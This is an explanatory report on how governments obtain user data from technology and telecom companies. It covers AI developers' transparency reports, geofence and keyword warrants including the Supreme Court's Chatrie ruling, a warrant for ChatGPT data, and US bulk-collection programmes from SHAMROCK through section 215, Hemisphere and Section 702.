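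A company can report in narrower bands if it gives less detail or waits longer. Apple and Microsoft separate content from non-content demands and report in bands of 500. OpenAI combines all demands and reports 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic waits a year and reports 0 to 99 demands for 2024, targeting 0 to 99 accounts.

OpenAI's band includes zero, but the actual number of demands could be almost as high as the 309 ordinary requests it received in the same period. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, writes "None" for each half-year from 2020 to mid-2025, but OpenAI's choice of a band does not prove that it received any demands.

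At larger companies, FISA orders for content cover many more accounts than the small number of orders suggests. Apple's report for the second half of 2025 lists 500 to 999 of these orders, covering 77,500 to 77,999 accounts. All the ordinary account requests Apple received from US agencies in that half-year covered 52,948 accounts. Microsoft received fewer than 500 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, affecting at least 33,500 accounts, an average of at least 67 per order. Microsoft cautions that one person may have several accounts and that receiving an order does not mean it disclosed anything.

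Twitter wanted to publish exact numbers, so it refused the compromise that Google, Microsoft and others accepted (Robertson, *Twitter says secret government requests affect ‘millionths of one percent’ of users*). It had sued the government in October 2014, arguing that the restrictions violated its freedom of speech. The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against Twitter in *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), accepting that precise figures could help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, so the bands remain in force.

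### What the totals leave out

One request can cover thousands of people. In the second half of 2025, Chinese authorities sent Apple 1,260 requests about 422,030 devices, mostly for tax investigations. Vietnam sent six requests about 19,902 devices, and Apple provided data in response to one. These cases are visible only because Apple publishes the number of devices as well as requests.

Reverse searches are harder to see in request counts because they don't start from a named user. Abdalla (2026) notes in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that US investigators have already tried to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts the user had shared with an undercover agent. Such a demand adds one request to OpenAI's total. OpenAI reports how many accounts it disclosed, but not how many it searched to find them.

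Agencies can also get data from a company's business customers. Of 190 requests about Microsoft's enterprise customers, 96 ended without Microsoft disclosing data, in some cases because it persuaded the agency to go to the customer. Microsoft's figures leave out any data the customer then hands over, as well as requests that agencies send straight to the customer. Anthropic has a similar policy of redirecting agencies to the customer, and since AI developers sell heavily to businesses, their totals could miss a lot of government access to chats.

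These figures also exclude private lawsuits. OpenAI (2026) handles civil demands for user data through a separate process, so its government totals omit the 20 million chats it produced in the New York Times case. Those chats outnumber the 392 disclosed accounts by about 50,000 to one.

The totals likewise exclude data that companies volunteer and data that agencies buy. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter for comparison. OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of the year. When an agency buys data from a broker, the company that first collected it may never learn of the sale.

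Some governments do not need to send requests. Ross describes "direct access" arrangements that let authorities read a company's data streams without asking or even telling the company, which could then truthfully report very few demands. Ross also finds that transparency reports do not seem to cover government demands to change a model's training data or guardrails, so a state could influence what a chatbot tells millions of people without those demands appearing in the reports.

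### What low counts can show about population-level monitoring

According to OpenAI's figures for the second half of 2025, ordinary requests led to disclosures about at most 392 accounts, and national security demands affected at most 249. The total is at most 641 accounts, or about one for every 1.2 million weekly users. If the figures are accurate, the US government and others were not using demands for individual accounts to monitor ChatGPT's users as a whole.

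The ceiling applies only to accounts that OpenAI counted as disclosed or affected. If a government had OpenAI scan every conversation for a phrase and return the 20 accounts that matched, OpenAI could report one request and 20 accounts. The published rate would barely change even though most users would have had their chats searched.

A company can tell the public more by stating which kinds of demand it has never received. Apple writes that it "has not received any orders for bulk data" to date, and readers could reasonably ask why if a later report omitted that statement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports for the same half-year contain no such statement. The omission is not evidence that either company received a bulk order, but if they could state that they had never been ordered to search all users' chats, users would learn something they can't infer from a low total number of requests.

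## Searches that start with a place, a search term or a prompt

Police often have a crime scene but no suspect, and so no account to name in a warrant. They can then use a reverse search, which starts from a place, a search term or a prompt. The best-documented kind is the geofence warrant, in which police draw a boundary on a map and ask whose phones were inside it at a certain time.

### From 500 million users to three names

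On May 20, 2019, a man gave a credit union teller in Midlothian, Virginia, a note demanding $100,000. He then drew a gun and left with $195,000. Witnesses and security footage showed that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but police learned nothing else about him. More than three weeks later, they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's location records. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Chatrie*, and the opinions describe the search in detail.

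Google had worked out a three-step procedure for such warrants with law enforcement officials. In this case, it produced the following:

| Step | What Google gave the police | Area | Period | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations without names | Within 150 metres of the credit union | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Locations without names | Anywhere | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Identifying details, such as names and phone numbers | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3 |

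More than 500 million people had turned on Location History, and Google kept all their records in one central store. Google could not know in advance which of them had been near the credit union, so it had to search the whole store to find the 19 who had.

One of the three named users was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential neighbourhood right after it. According to Justice Alito's dissent, this lead may have produced evidence including a matching gun, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and a confession. Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed.

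Leaving names out of the records in the second step gave the other users limited protection. For three of the nine phones, the records showed trips to or from places that included homes, a school and a hospital. A trip that ends at a house can be enough to identify someone without Google's help.

The magistrate had little control over whose movements the police examined. The warrant said that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" but did not say how. Justice Jackson points out in her concurrence that the police first asked for additional location data and account details for all 19 users, and settled for nine only because Google insisted. Google, which had no duty to judge probable cause, did more to protect the other ten users than the court that issued the warrant.

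Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2021 it said geofence warrants made up over a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received such warrants, but Google is the only company known to have responded, as Chief Judge Diaz noted in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Chatrie* (2025).

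If every warrant in 2020 had produced records on 19 users, police would have received about 209,000 sets of location records, fewer than one for every thousand Americans. The figure of 19 comes from one case, which is a weak basis for an average, but the estimate suggests that police saw data on only a small fraction of the population, while Google repeatedly searched the records of a large part of it.

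That fraction included innocent people. NBC News reported in 2020 on Zachary McCoy of Gainesville, Florida, who learned from Google that police wanted data from his account. He had used a fitness app to record his bike rides, and one ride had taken him past a burgled house three times within an hour on the day of the burglary. McCoy could fight the warrant only because Google had notified him. He hired a lawyer, and the authorities withdrew it.

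### What the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie*

Chatrie wanted the courts to exclude the location data. The trial judge agreed that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the data under the good-faith exception, which had also let prosecutors use Warshak's emails. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit then held that the police had not conducted a search. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on that question and upheld the conviction in a one-sentence opinion.

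The U.S. Supreme Court held in June 2026 that they had. Justice Kagan's majority opinion relies mainly on *Carpenter*, where the Court had stressed that people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that police can use cell-site records to reconstruct anyone's past movements. Kagan found Location History more intrusive than cell-site records. It could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on, and it worked as a personal journal because users consulted it themselves, for example to remember a restaurant.

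The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that a short trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally can reveal a great deal. She added that the length of the extract matters less when police can choose it with hindsight from a record of everything. The government conceded that tracking a person into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search. This hurt its case, because officers cannot know where a phone went until they look.

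The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, since only about a third of Google's account holders had turned the feature on. The majority answered that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompts did not explain how often Google would record users' location or that police might obtain the records. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires them to choose an app or a feature, so if that choice removed constitutional protection, very little on a phone would still be protected.

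Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the records as Chatrie's property. He thought the search began when the government compelled Google to go through Chatrie's data, before any officer had seen it. In every kind of reverse search, this reasoning would extend the Fourth Amendment to the company's scan as well as to the results it hands over.

Alito's dissent compares Google to a travel agency that keeps a log of a customer's trips under a contract. He argues that for most of American history, a grand jury could have demanded the log without searching the customer. He would have limited *Carpenter* to long periods of tracking that a phone user cannot avoid. In this case, the police obtained two hours of data, centred on a public place, from a service Chatrie had opted into. Justice Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that it did not cover this case.

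The majority has the better argument on duration, because a two-hour limit protects nobody if police can pick any two hours from years of records. Alito is more persuasive when he asks why location data should be protected and bank records should not. Card payments can also show which clinics and bars a person visits, and the majority does not explain the difference.

### Whether any geofence warrant can be valid

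The U.S. Supreme Court sent *Chatrie* back to the Fourth Circuit without deciding whether the warrant was lawful. The Fourth Circuit must consider each of the three steps separately. It must decide whether police had probable cause to examine the records of everyone in the area, most of whom had nothing to do with the robbery, and whether the warrant described the search precisely enough when it let officers choose whom to look at more closely.

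Chatrie compares the first step to a general warrant, an open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Fifth Circuit took that view of geofence warrants in *United States v. Smith* (2024), which binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The law professor Orin Kerr disagreed in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), arguing that a geofence warrant is valid if it is narrow enough in time and space, and that the first step in *Chatrie* met that test. He considered the second step unclear. Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional, because officers could obtain more sensitive data without going back to a magistrate.

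Courts could therefore compromise by allowing a small geofence but requiring police to return to a judge before they track anyone outside it or learn anyone's name. That would preserve most of the method's value to investigators and let a judge, rather than the police and the company, decide how to narrow the search.

A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the court had scheduled oral argument by October 20. Chatrie will probably gain nothing even if the court finds the warrant too broad, because most of its judges have already said that the good-faith exception applies.

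Google had already ended its own role in July 2025 by moving Location History onto users' devices. Users can still see where they have been, but police who want those records would have to start with a particular person's phone, which is of little use when they don't know whose phone to look for.

Other companies still hold location data centrally. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it keeps them. After *Chatrie*, police would normally need a warrant for those records, though the majority left room for exceptions in emergencies.

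### Searching for a search term

In a keyword warrant, police ask a search engine company who looked up a particular name, address or phrase. They use these warrants to find suspects in difficult cases, according to WHYY's *Police are finding suspects based on their online searches*.

The Colorado Supreme Court was the first state high court to rule on a keyword warrant, in *People v. Seymour* (2023). Police investigating a Denver house fire that killed five people had asked Google who searched for the address in roughly the two weeks before the fire. The court held that people have a protected interest in their search history, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

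Pennsylvania's high court considered a warrant for search terms in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*. In 2016, a man abducted a woman from her home and raped her. State police obtained a warrant for all Google searches for her name or address in the week before the attack, and Google's records showed two searches for the address hours before it. TechSpot reports that police traced the searches to John Kurtz. He was later convicted of that assault and others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025).

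The court upheld his conviction in December 2025, and Justice Wecht's opinion compared Google to the banks and telephone companies of the older third-party cases. Kerr (2025), in *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?*, points out that only three of the seven justices took the position that Pennsylvanians have no privacy in their searches. A fourth said she would agree if she had to decide, but that she did not have to. Several headlines nevertheless presented that position as the court's ruling. Wecht's opinion also concerned only "unprotected" searches, and set aside people who hide their connection with a virtual private network. For The Defense's *Searching Can Get You Searched* (2026) calls this limit key to the decision.

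*Chatrie*, decided six months later, weakens those three justices' reasoning. NC Criminal Law concludes that it casts serious doubt on applying the third-party doctrine to digital information, including search terms. The government could still argue that search terms are different, because a person who types a query wants Google to read it and respond, whereas Location History runs in the background. That distinction is real but may not be enough, because people also want Google to process their emails, and the majority listed emails among the things that users reasonably regard as their own.

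Even if courts agree that a keyword search requires a warrant, they still have to decide when a judge may issue one. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant for everyone who searched for a street address. The results could include an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. EFF argues that such warrants violate the privacy of countless innocent people.

### The police case for reverse searches

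The strongest argument for reverse searches is that some serious crimes would otherwise go unsolved. The police in *Chatrie* had run out of leads, and Kurtz had attacked more than one victim. The same search can also find accomplices and witnesses, as the officers in *Chatrie* told the magistrate.

Supporters can also point out that a reverse search may expose fewer people than ordinary police work. Officers who knock on every door near a crime scene learn the names of everyone they speak to, while in *Chatrie* Google withheld names until the final step, when it revealed three. A match is only a lead, and prosecutors still need other evidence to convict.

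How often the method works is harder to establish, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about it. Cases that reach appeals courts are a poor sample because they nearly always involve a search that found someone to prosecute. A search that led nowhere, or led to someone like McCoy, rarely produces a published opinion. Police could make a much stronger case for these warrants by publishing how many led to a conviction and how many people each one exposed.

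### The first known warrant for ChatGPT data

The federal warrant to OpenAI that became public in October 2025 shows how an investigator can use a prompt to find a person. Homeland Security Investigations was trying to identify the administrator of several child sexual abuse sites on the dark web. In chats with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT, described particular prompts and shared all or part of the replies.

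The prompts were innocuous. In one, the user asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, according to Forbes, which found the warrant in court records in Maine. The government could use the prompts to connect an anonymous man on a hidden website to an account with a name and payment details. It asked OpenAI for those details and for the user's other conversations. OpenAI sent an Excel spreadsheet, but Pfefferkorn notes that its contents are not public. The government has since arrested a suspect.

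This was technically a reverse search, because the agent had no account name and OpenAI had to find the account from the text, but legally it was much closer to a targeted request. Pfefferkorn considers it properly scoped because the agent was looking for one specific person, whom the affidavit gave ample reason to link to the sites, and because the warrant covered only an account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies. A chatbot rarely writes the same long answer twice, so an innocent user was very unlikely to match.

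A warrant to identify everyone who asked about a planned protest march would have neither safeguard. Suppose that one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had asked where the march would start. The search would identify 8,000 people, including marchers, journalists, shopkeepers on the route and drivers hoping to avoid it. The police would have no reason to suspect any particular person, and nearly all of them would have done nothing illegal.

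A search for people who asked how to obtain an abortion could do more harm even if it matched fewer people. Each name would reveal something sensitive about that person, even if the police read nothing else in the chat. Withholding names at first would also protect people less than it did with location data, because people often tell a chatbot their age, job, town and medical history in the same conversation.

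Searches of chatbot conversations could be broader than keyword warrants. A keyword warrant identifies people who typed certain words, but a company could use a language model to find everyone who discussed a subject, however they phrased it. That would catch more of the people police are looking for, but also many more uninvolved people. There is no public record of a government demanding this kind of search from an AI developer.

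Some prompt searches would be easier to defend. If a bomber had used an unusual combination of parts, police might seek the users who had asked about that exact combination in the weeks before the attack. Such a search could return a handful of accounts, each with an obvious connection to the crime. But OpenAI would still have to scan an enormous number of chats to find them, and under Gorsuch's reasoning, that scan would itself be a search of the data of everyone whose chats it covered.

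OpenAI requires that a demand unambiguously identify the account, which gives it a reason to object to broad prompt searches. But a company's policy does not bind a judge, and Pfefferkorn warns that prosecutors may look for judges willing to approve such searches. Google has resisted at least some keyword warrants, and OpenAI could do the same. Its willingness to go to court would matter most where a gag order kept users from learning about the search, because they could not challenge it themselves.

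## Bulk collection through American telephone and telegraph companies

For much of the past century, American telegraph and telephone companies gave an intelligence agency a copy of the whole stream of communications, which the agency then searched itself. This went further than Google's reverse searches.

### Operation SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave US military intelligence access to international telegrams. The arrangement was due to end with the war, so in August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies to continue it voluntarily. Thirty years later, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church reconstructed these events in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

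An official at ITT refused. Western Union agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The Army's representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT's president gave in the same day, provided the Attorney General did not find the programme illegal. RCA also wanted to hear from the Attorney General first. The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part. A 1934 law restricted the disclosure of private messages, and executives also feared that the telegraph workers' union would expose them.

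The committee found no document in which Attorney General Tom Clark gave the promise the companies wanted, but all three were taking part by October. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA, on President Truman's behalf, that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year his office asked Congress to change the 1934 law. A Senate committee approved the amendment, though not unanimously, and the administration dropped it to avoid a floor debate. The companies obtained new assurances in 1949, and there is no evidence that they asked again.

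The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, took over the programme when it was created in 1952. RCA and ITT supplied most of their international traffic. Western Union sorted its own and passed on only the telegrams of certain foreign targets, plus everything sent to one country. At first the NSA received microfilm and miles of punched paper tape, far too much to select messages by their content. RCA switched to magnetic tape in the early 1960s, and by 1964 the NSA's computers could pick out telegrams that contained particular names. Couriers took the tapes to NSA headquarters in Maryland and returned them the same day. In 1966 the CIA rented an office in Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company, so that the NSA could copy the tapes there instead.

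The companies believed that the NSA wanted only foreign traffic, but they never asked what it did with the rest. They had decided at the start to keep no documents, according to the Church Committee (1975). In 1968 a Western Union vice president came across the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. When an official asked the NSA's courier about it, the courier said he did not know the basis for the arrangement. The companies and the NSA both denied that any money or favours had changed hands.

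In SHAMROCK's later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month, or 1.8 million a year, in a country of more than 200 million people. The companies carried only international messages, and the Church Committee found no evidence that the NSA ever received domestic telegrams. The bulk collection was therefore very large but missed most communication between Americans.

### The watch lists

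The NSA used "watch lists" of names and phrases to select messages from SHAMROCK and from other international links it monitored. In the early 1960s the lists included a few Americans, mainly people who had dealings in Cuba or might threaten the President. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA to look for foreign influence on "peace" groups and "Black Power" organizations, and other agencies soon sent in names. By 1973 about 1,200 Americans had appeared on this civil disturbance list, around 950 of them at the FBI's request. A separate drug trafficking list included 450 Americans.

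Between 1969 and 1973, the NSA sent other agencies about 2,000 reports based on the civil disturbance list. About a tenth came from messages between two Americans. Most of the intercepted messages were personal or concerned rallies that were already public knowledge. One mentioned a senator's wife, and another was a correspondent's report from Southeast Asia to his magazine in New York. The NSA's director, General Lew Allen, testified that the agency's work had helped prevent a major terrorist act, but the committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for or control of the protest movements.

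NSA officials knew that this work fell outside the agency's usual mission. From 1969, under the codename MINARET, they kept the agency's name off the reports and stored them apart from its normal files.

The Justice Department learned of the lists in 1973, after it asked the intelligence agencies about possible surveillance of a defendant in a criminal case. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the lists were of "questionable legality", and the agency stopped using them against Americans. SHAMROCK continued until the Defense Secretary ended it on May 15, 1975. The NSA's stated reasons were that the telegrams had lost their value and the risk of exposure had grown.

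That risk came partly from the Senate. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalls that he was 30 when he and one colleague were assigned to investigate what people saw as the most secretive US intelligence agency. The government refused to provide witnesses for a public session, so Senator Church read the committee's findings on SHAMROCK aloud on November 6, 1975. In March 1976, executives of RCA Global and Western Union International were on the witness list for the House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights' *Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976).

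Congress responded by passing FISA in 1978. The law created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which reviews applications for intelligence surveillance, mostly in secret. For its first quarter-century the court dealt with requests about a specific person, place or account. This history comes from the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

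### Room 641A, Qwest and the immunity law

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorized the NSA to bypass the court. The agency could intercept certain international calls and emails without a warrant and collect non-content data on telephone and internet communications in bulk, but it again needed the companies' help.

Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave the most detailed public account of how the company provided the NSA with access to internet traffic. In a sworn statement for *Hepting v. AT&T*, a lawsuit that EFF brought in 2006, he described AT&T's building on Folsom Street in San Francisco. Optical splitters there divided the light in the fibre-optic cables that linked AT&T to other internet networks. One copy of the traffic continued to its destination, and the other went to a locked room, 641A, which held equipment that could analyze data as it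 arrived. Only a technician with NSA clearance could work in the room. Klein had also heard from colleagues about similar rooms in other West Coast cities.

A splitter copies everything on a cable, including messages between two Americans. Klein could document the wiring, but he did not know what the equipment in the room selected or what the NSA kept. His evidence therefore establishes that AT&T's network could intercept messages on a mass scale, but it reveals less about how many people's messages the agency read.

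In May 2006, USA Today revealed that Qwest, the main telephone company in 14 western and midwestern states, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. According to a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time of the request, Nacchio asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process, learned that it had none and did not want to seek any, and concluded that handing over the records would break the law. The government did not take Qwest to court over the refusal. Nacchio later claimed, as part of his defence against insider trading charges, that the government had withheld contracts from Qwest in retaliation. The jury convicted him, and no court established whether the claim was true.

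The companies that had cooperated faced dozens of lawsuits. In July 2008 Congress required courts to dismiss these cases if the Attorney General certified that the President had authorized a company's help after September 11 and that the company had received written assurances that the programme was lawful. Supporters argued that companies should not be held liable for trusting the government in an emergency, and that liability might make them hesitate to help in the next one. Opponents replied that the threat of lawsuits was one of the few reasons a company had to check whether a secret request was legal. A judge dismissed *Hepting* and the related cases in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity law in 2011. The law gave AT&T and other companies protection that Forrestal had been able to promise only for as long as he was in office.

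Later events give the opponents' argument some support. After the New York Times exposed the interception of calls and emails in December 2005, the telephone companies began to worry about the call records they were still supplying. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, their concern led the government to seek a court order for those records.

### The section 215 telephone records programme

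Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act allowed the FBI to ask the FISC for "any tangible things" needed for a terrorism investigation, and from 2006 it required the FBI to show that those things were relevant. The government argued that all telephone records were relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere among billions of others, and analysts could find them only with the complete set. On May 24, 2006, Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request in a ten-page order that did not explain why he accepted this argument. No FISC judge published an opinion on the question until August 2013.

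The court renewed its approval about every 90 days, ordering each company to supply new call records daily and to keep the order secret. Each record contained the two telephone numbers and the date, time and length of the call. It did not contain names, what the callers said or the location of a mobile phone, although the government could easily match a number to a name in other ways. The NSA had to delete a record after five years unless it had appeared in the results of a search.

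Most of the records concerned calls within the United States. The Board described the programme as covering the calls of most Americans, which makes it population-level monitoring even though nobody looked at the vast majority of the records. In February 2014, however, officials told the Washington Post that the NSA was by then collecting less than 30% of Americans' call records because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones. Most people probably still appeared in the database, since one call to a number on a covered network was enough.

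### How contact chaining worked

Analysts could search the database only by starting from a "seed", a number that one of 22 designated officials had approved because of a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism. The software then listed every number that had been in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out.

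The Board worked through an example in which each number has 75 contacts that have not yet appeared in the chain:

| Distance from the seed | Calculation | New telephone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 75 | 75 |
| Two steps | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| Three steps | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |

One suspicious number therefore leads to more than 420,000 others. The analyst could see the complete calling history of everyone within two steps. If a suspect has called a dentist's office, the dentist's other patients are two steps from the suspect, and everyone those patients call is three steps away.

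Real chains would often be smaller, because friends and relatives share many contacts. Businesses with thousands of callers would make them larger, although NSA technicians removed some high-volume numbers from the database.

The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. If each seed reached just over 420,000 numbers, again with no overlap, 300 seeds would reach more than 120 million. That year the FISC approved an automated process that periodically ran the searches and copied the results into a second database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting the person whose number they entered, and the court's orders did not require the NSA to log these searches. The suspicion test protected people who were more than three steps from every seed, but it gave much less protection to anyone whose records were already in the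 store.

The NSA had earlier broken even the basic rule. In January 2009 the Justice Department discovered that the agency had been automatically comparing incoming records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the test. The agency said it had thought the rule applied only to records already archived. Judge Reggie Walton of the FISC wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". He let the collection continue but, for a time, required analysts to get the court's approval for each number they searched. The Board attributed the violations to the system's size and complexity and found no evidence of deliberate abuse.

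### What the programme contributed to counterterrorism

The public learned about the programme on June 5, 2013, when the Guardian published a FISC order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The government defended the programme as a fast way to find out whether a suspect abroad had contacts in the United States. It said a central database let analysts follow links across companies and several years of calls, which would be harder with separate requests to each company. Officials also argued that intelligence work is cumulative, so it was unfair to judge a tool by whether it alone had stopped a plot.

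The Board accepted that last point and looked for smaller benefits too. It had access to classified files on the 12 cases in which the intelligence agencies said the records had contributed to a success. It sorted them by type of benefit, and some cases counted more than once:

| Benefit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US link | 5 |
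| Helped to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot | 0 |

Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. Investigators discovered it by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The telephone records later supplied a new number for one of the plotters, but the FBI already knew about him. The previously unknown suspect in the table was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

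The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the programme had not made "a concrete difference" in any investigation of a threat to the United States. It also found that section 215 did not authorize the programme, partly because a record of everybody's calls cannot be relevant to a particular investigation in any meaningful sense. Two of the Board's five members disagreed with that legal conclusion and with the recommendation to end the programme.

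The finding on effectiveness is hard to dismiss, because the Board examined cases that the agencies themselves had chosen as successes. The strongest reply is that the database was insurance against a large domestic plot, and that seven years without one for it to uncover may be too short a test. But this insurance required the government to keep a record of whom most of the country had called.

### The appeals courts and the 2015 replacement

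In May 2015 the Second Circuit appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 had never authorized the programme, but it did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. That August, in a separate case, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., lifted an injunction against the collection because the plaintiffs had not shown clearly enough that the NSA had taken their own records. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit held in Moalin's appeal that the collection had violated FISA and might well have been unconstitutional, but it upheld his conviction because the records had not tainted the evidence at his trial.

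Congress had meanwhile replaced the programme with the USA Freedom Act of June 2015. Under the new system the records stayed with the telephone companies. The NSA needed the FISC's approval for each seed, and the companies then supplied records up to two steps away. The government's annual statistics show that this still produced enormous numbers:

| Year | Targets | Call records the NSA received |
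|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million |

These totals include duplicates and count calls rather than people. Even so, under a law that Congress had passed to end bulk collection, the government collected an average of more than 13 million records per target in 2017.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had received under the replacement system since 2015, because companies had sent some records it had no right to hold, and it could not separate these from the rest. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The Board reported that year that the system had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, one of which led the FBI to open an investigation.

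### Hemisphere

AT&T also searches its own call records for the police, under a programme called Hemisphere that the New York Times revealed in 2013. An officer sends AT&T an administrative subpoena, and the company searches more than a trillion records, according to *Sen. Wyden Reveals New Details about the Massive Hemisphere Surveillance Program* (2023) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. EPIC says the records include location information and that federal, state and local agencies use the service. Documents it obtained in a lawsuit show that the FBI and the border agency also gained access. The database covers calls that pass through AT&T's switches, so it includes customers of other companies.

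Officers can ask for "two levels" of records: the target's calls and those of everyone who communicated with the target. If each person has 75 contacts, such a request exposes the full calling histories of 75 other people and leads to another 5,625 numbers. Commsrisk's *AT&T Implicated in Trillion CDR Surveillance Program* notes that those people may be victims or have no connection to a crime.

The government pays for the service. A letter from Senator Ron Wyden to the Justice Department (Wyden, 2023) traces regular White House funding back to 2009. The Obama administration suspended it in 2013, the year the press exposed Hemisphere, but the programme continued with other federal money under a blander name, "Data Analytical Services". The Trump administration restored the White House funding in 2017, and it stopped again in 2021. WIRED reports a total of at least $6.1 million since 2013,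 and it is unclear how much AT&T has received from other federal budgets.

Under Hemisphere, AT&T keeps the database itself, while the section 215 programme gave the government a copy. Each Hemisphere search also targets a particular number, though it draws in the target's contacts. But the NSA was supposed to use its records only against terrorism and under a court's supervision, whereas local police can use AT&T's in ordinary criminal cases without asking a judge. AT&T says that it must comply with lawful subpoenas, but that does not explain why it has so many records to search. Federal rules require telephone companies to keep billing records of toll calls for only 18 months, yet police training slides from Hemisphere's early years advertised records going back to 1987.

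## Section 702 and the intelligence directives served on internet companies

Telephone companies could tell the NSA who had called whom, but internet companies hold the messages themselves, including those of the many foreigners who use American services. In 2007 Congress passed the temporary Protect America Act, which let agencies obtain foreigners' messages without a judge's approval for each person. Congress replaced it in 2008 with Section 702 of FISA. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the agencies are still collecting messages under orders issued before then.

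### From a yearly certification to a search

Section 702 collection starts with certifications that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write each year. These describe the kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies want and do not have to name anybody. The FISC has approved four kinds so far, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI): foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. The officials also submit rules on whom analysts may target, how they must handle information about Americans, and how they may search what they have collected. The court reviews these rules and the agencies' record of breaking them, and can approve the certifications and rules for up to a year.

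The court sometimes refuses approval. In February 2025 it rejected the first version of the drug certification because the rules for the NSA and CIA did not explicitly require information about an American to be necessary to a foreign intelligence purpose, rather than merely related to one. It approved an amended version two months later.

After the FISC approves a certification, the government can serve a directive on a provider, ordering it to help. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a provider can challenge a directive before the FISC. If the provider refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold it in contempt.

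Analysts at the NSA and FBI choose individual targets only after that. For each target, an analyst picks a "selector", such as an email address, and writes down the facts that suggest its user is a foreigner, is abroad, and is likely to have or send foreign intelligence. The user doesn't have to be a suspected terrorist or spy, so an ordinary diplomat could qualify. No judge approves the choice, though Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's decisions afterwards.

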